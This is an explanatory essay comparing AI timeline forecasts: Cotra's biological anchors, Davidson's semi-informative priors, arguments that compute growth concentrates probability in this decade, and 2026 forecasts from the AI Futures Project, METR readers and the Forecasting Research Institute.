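Cotra's 2020 report asked when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence, then estimated how much computation it took to "train" one. That quantity has no single definition, so the report used six, which Epoch AI lists with the weight Cotra gave to each:

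| Anchor | What a transformative model would need | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
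| Long horizon | A brain-like network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. With a longer horizon, each training example requires more compute. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

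The second half of the method projects what a developer can afford. After 2025, Cotra expected spending on the largest run to double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Together:

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

Affordable effective compute would therefore grow about 2.5× a year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution below the affordable amount. That probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

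The main error in Cotra's forecast was its low rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 3× a year instead of 1.32×, effective compute grows 5.6× a year, and crossing eight orders of magnitude takes 11 years instead of about 20. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding on image recognition and assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra should have assumed faster progress instead, because progress has been faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. It also describes a similar correction by John Crox to Tom Davidson's 2023 model, where raising the growth of effective compute from 3.6× to 10.7× a year moved the date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

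The growth rates matter far more than the choice of anchor. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required but took prices, spending and efficiency from a panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. This moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn criticized Cotra for entering the halving times as single numbers. Ranges would have shown more clearly how much the forecast depended on them.

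GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of where the largest run now stands on Cotra's scale. If it used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and algorithms have improved 3× a year since mid-2020, a developer using 2020 algorithms would have needed about 10³⁰ FLOP to match it. That is above the lifetime median but well below the other medians. If algorithms have improved 10× a year, the developer would have needed about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, which is also above the short-horizon and genome medians. If compute grows 5× a year from here, the largest run would reach the medium-horizon median in mid-2030 with algorithms improving 3× a year, or in mid-2027 with algorithms improving 10× a year. Both dates could easily be too early, because compute in the largest known run has recently grown more slowly than 5× a year, and efficiency gains on today's benchmarks may not fully carry over to a transformative model.

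### Counting failed trials

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, avoided estimating the requirement at all. The report asks what someone should expect who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Each unit of effort counts as a trial that could have succeeded, and each failure lowers the estimated chance of success on the next one:

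chance on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance someone would have given the very first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With v = 1, Davidson's usual choice, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from its record alone. Applied to AI, it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson instead chose N = 300 for one-year trials by comparing AGI with other ambitious research. In 11 examples of scientific fields reaching major goals, for instance, the median time was 75 years. Davidson considers all these comparisons weak. With N = 300 and 64 failed years by 2020, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 is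 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%.

The answer changes with the unit of effort, because some inputs have grown much faster than others:

| One trial | Central estimate of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years so far | 8% |
| A 1% rise in the compute of the largest training run so far | 15% |

Davidson combined the three, gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and reached an overall estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

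When trials are defined by compute, each 1% increase in compute counts as one trial, so the number of trials per year is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of 1.01. Growth of 5× a year gives about 162 trials. If spending stopped growing and only price-performance improved, by 1.49× a year, there would be about 40.

One of Davidson's ways of setting the first-trial chance for compute implies that N is about 6,300, with about 4,100 failures by 2020. The growth from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra adds about 800 more, so the chance on the next trial is now roughly 1 in 11,200. Over a year:

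- at 5× growth, 162 / (11,200 + 161) ≈ 1.4%
- at 1.49× growth, 40 / (11,200 + 39) ≈ 0.4%

Davidson also tried starting the count at 10²¹ FLOP, assuming that smaller runs could not have succeeded and that there was a 50% chance of success by the time a run matched evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP. This raises the two results to about 2.6% and 0.7%. In both versions, faster compute growth makes success within the year about four times as likely, but the chance remains small.

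The estimate is small because the method ignores how capable current models are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the report's near-term estimates too high, since AI was nowhere near AGI. The same omission now probably makes them too low. Spending has also exceeded the report's assumptions. Its conservative case assumed the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036, but Grok 4 cost about five times that in 2025.

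Counting compute this way also leaves out better methods. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it would not count as a trial. Between February 2025 and September 2026, the compute used in the largest known run roughly doubled, which counts as only about 70 trials, yet the trend in record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 22 points.

Davidson acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume every trial has the same chance of success, since this implies that AGI was most likely in the first year of research. Davidson therefore tried a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements, while holding the chance of success in the first century fixed. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, so this assumption matters less than the choice of N. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors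 over AI timelines"* made the more fundamental objection that a "first trial" has no clear meaning. Davidson partly answers this by choosing N so that the chance of success over, say, 20 years stays the same however finely one divides the effort. This removes the arbitrary unit, but one still has to choose the chance over 20 years by judgement.

### Why the next few years might matter most

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the chance of AGI is concentrated in this decade because compute is crossing orders of magnitude unusually fast. Spending can rise from millions of dollars to billions quite easily, but it can't keep multiplying once it takes up a large share of the economy.

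Cotra (2022) had made a similar argument two years earlier. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. A reader pointed out that the probability therefore rose by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only one point a year afterwards. Cotra replied that this might be reasonable, because the spending boom would be hard to sustain if it did not produce transformative AI, and the probability would rise more slowly once inputs grew more slowly.

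A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. The chance of reaching it in the first year is then the number of orders of magnitude crossed that year, divided by ten:

| Case | Growth in effective compute | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5× and efficiency 3× | 15× | 12% |
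| Spending stops growing, efficiency still grows 3× | 4.5× | 6.5% |
| Spending stops growing and efficiency slows in proportion to compute | 2.0× | 2.9% |

Flat spending cuts the chance of transformative AI by about half if algorithms keep improving and by three quarters if they don't. The argument is therefore much stronger if algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. Whether it does is still an open question.

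It also depends on the required compute being attainable. If a transformative model needs something like the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP, this decade's growth won't be enough. And a sharp fall in probability after a particular year makes sense only if one knows when growth will slow. Another commenter told Cotra that uncertainty about the date should smooth out the drop. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that compute scaling would start slowing in about four years, which is an imprecise date but consistent with the limits on growth discussed earlier.

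### Do more runs mean more chances?

It is tempting to treat each large run as a separate draw from a lottery. Suppose developers make several attempts of the same size and each has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on how closely their outcomes are linked:

| Number of runs | Independent outcomes | Partly shared outcomes | Fully shared outcomes |
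|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

In the partly shared case, there is a 50% chance that current methods can work at this scale. If they can, each run has an independent 20% chance of success; otherwise, every run fails. Doubling the number of runs from 10 to 20 adds only about five percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds. Ten failures would reduce the chance that the methods can work from 50% to about 10%, and the chance that an eleventh run succeeds to about 2%.

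The outcomes of real training runs are probably highly correlated. Most leading developers train Transformers on similar data, use similar reinforcement learning, and rely on the same few types of chip. Under a scaling law, two runs with the same design and compute should reach almost the same prediction error. If one is too small to produce a transformative model, the other almost certainly is too. The projected rise to hundreds of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore add much less to the chance of success than it would if the outcomes were independent.

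The link is only partial, though. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in how efficiently models used compute, even after accounting for developer and date. OpenAI's early success with reasoning models also shows that one developer can find a method its rivals lack, so additional developers help most when they try something different.

A larger run or a new method can change the outcome for everyone, because it may remove the obstacle that made all earlier runs fail. Davidson's definition of a compute trial partly reflects this by counting a run that is 1% larger, but not a second run of the same size.

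### The required compute may not be a fixed number

All three approaches assume that some amount of compute would be enough, though nobody knows how much. The amount depends on what the model has to do. In 2020 Cotra imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, particularly in science. By 2022 Cotra thought that automating most of AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This lower requirement, which was unrelated to faster growth in compute, was the most important reason Cotra moved the median from 2050 to 2040.

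The answer also depends on how developers use the compute, as reasoning models have shown. The AI Futures Project, whose model relies on effective compute, concedes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that treating training compute as the single number behind capability seems "increasingly fraught". Transformative AI could also come from several specialised systems, none of which reaches the estimated compute requirement.

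Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had a deeper objection to Cotra's method. He expected a new approach to AI that couldn't be expressed as a gain in efficiency, just as no amount of money would have bought a working airliner in 1900. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that no such break had yet occurred and that progress had been mostly smooth. The idea of a compute requirement has therefore been useful for predicting steady progress, but that doesn't show there is a threshold at which a model becomes transformative.

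### From a capable model to a transformed world

Even a successful training run would not change the economy by itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI is transformative, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They contrast this with the view that superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. They are also setting up a research organisation to study these bottlenecks and the prospects for self-improving AI.

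Forecasts differ in the kind of target they use. Davidson forecasts AGI, a capability that exists as soon as the software works, while Cotra forecasts transformative AI, an effect on the world that companies and governments could delay for years. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, ten times as much compute would bring AGI forward more than transformative AI.

The disagreement is about whether institutions would still have to adapt before very capable AI could have large effects. They probably would in medicine or the courts, where people have to approve decisions and change how they work. This is less clear for AI research, which takes place inside a few companies that already use their own models heavily. A successful training run could therefore speed up further AI development well before it had much effect on the rest of the economy.

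### What current forecasts assume

Forecasts published in 2026 differ by about two decades, partly because they rest on different assumptions about the drivers. The AI Futures Project's August update combines trends in compute and human labour with algorithmic progress that speeds up as AI takes over research. It assumes AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

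The update includes a simplified model based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2× at the time and 20× for an automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028. The project also anchored its full model to revenue and to time horizons, and Kokotajlo took some confidence from the similar results. But all three methods extrapolate recent growth, so they could all be wrong in the same way if that growth slowed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, before accounting for any help from AI.

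In response to METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the project's dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow before 2028.

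In one method, they kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress as much as METR's report implied, which gave a median date of February 2027 for replacing the research staff. But even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the estimate of the speed-up was too high, so the few simulations that fit are a weak basis for predicting what comes next. The simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

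Other readers of the METR report were more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of an AI that can replace the research staff in 2027 at a little below 50%. Cotra, who now works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also quotes Cotra as saying the debate needs much more and better evidence.

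The outside panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave much later dates in April and May. The panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters gave this an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 if it happened this century. Experts gave a similar probability and a median of 2050.

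The panel forecast outcomes directly, so we can only infer what it expected of the drivers. Its short-term answers suggest that it expected progress to slow markedly. The longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people 1.5 hours at the time, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. If task length kept doubling at that rate, about every seven months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks, while superforecasters gave 2028. Some of the gap may reflect uncertainty, since a small chance of a long delay can move a median date. The panel gave all these answers before the METR report.

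| Forecast | Compute and investment | Algorithmic progress | Central date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Spending doubles every two years after 2025, up to a cap | Compute needs halve every two to three years | Transformative AI by 2050 |
| Davidson, 2021 | Largest run costs $100 million to $100 billion in 2036 | Compute trials don't count it | 8% chance of AGI by 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Projected trends, with no deliberate slowdown | Speeds up as AI automates research | Automated coder around 2028 |
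| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No deliberate slowdown | AI has already raised the pace 1.7× | 35–65% chance of automating white-collar work before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated, but short-term answers imply a slowdown | Outperforming most professionals in 2047–2050 |

These forecasts also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked a group of well-known forecasters and found that only one moved their date earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. This suggests that new models and reports strongly influence the dates, even though the long-run trends behind the forecasts change little in a few months.

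Different assumptions about compute growth can't explain much of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and forecasts of the late 2040s. If compute grows 5× in a year instead of 3×, the largest training run is only 1.7 times as big, a difference of less than a quarter of an order of magnitude. The forecasts for 2027 depend mainly on whether AI is already speeding up its own development as much as METR estimated. If it isn't, growth in compute and investment will matter far more, because small differences in yearly growth compound to several orders of magnitude by the 2040s.
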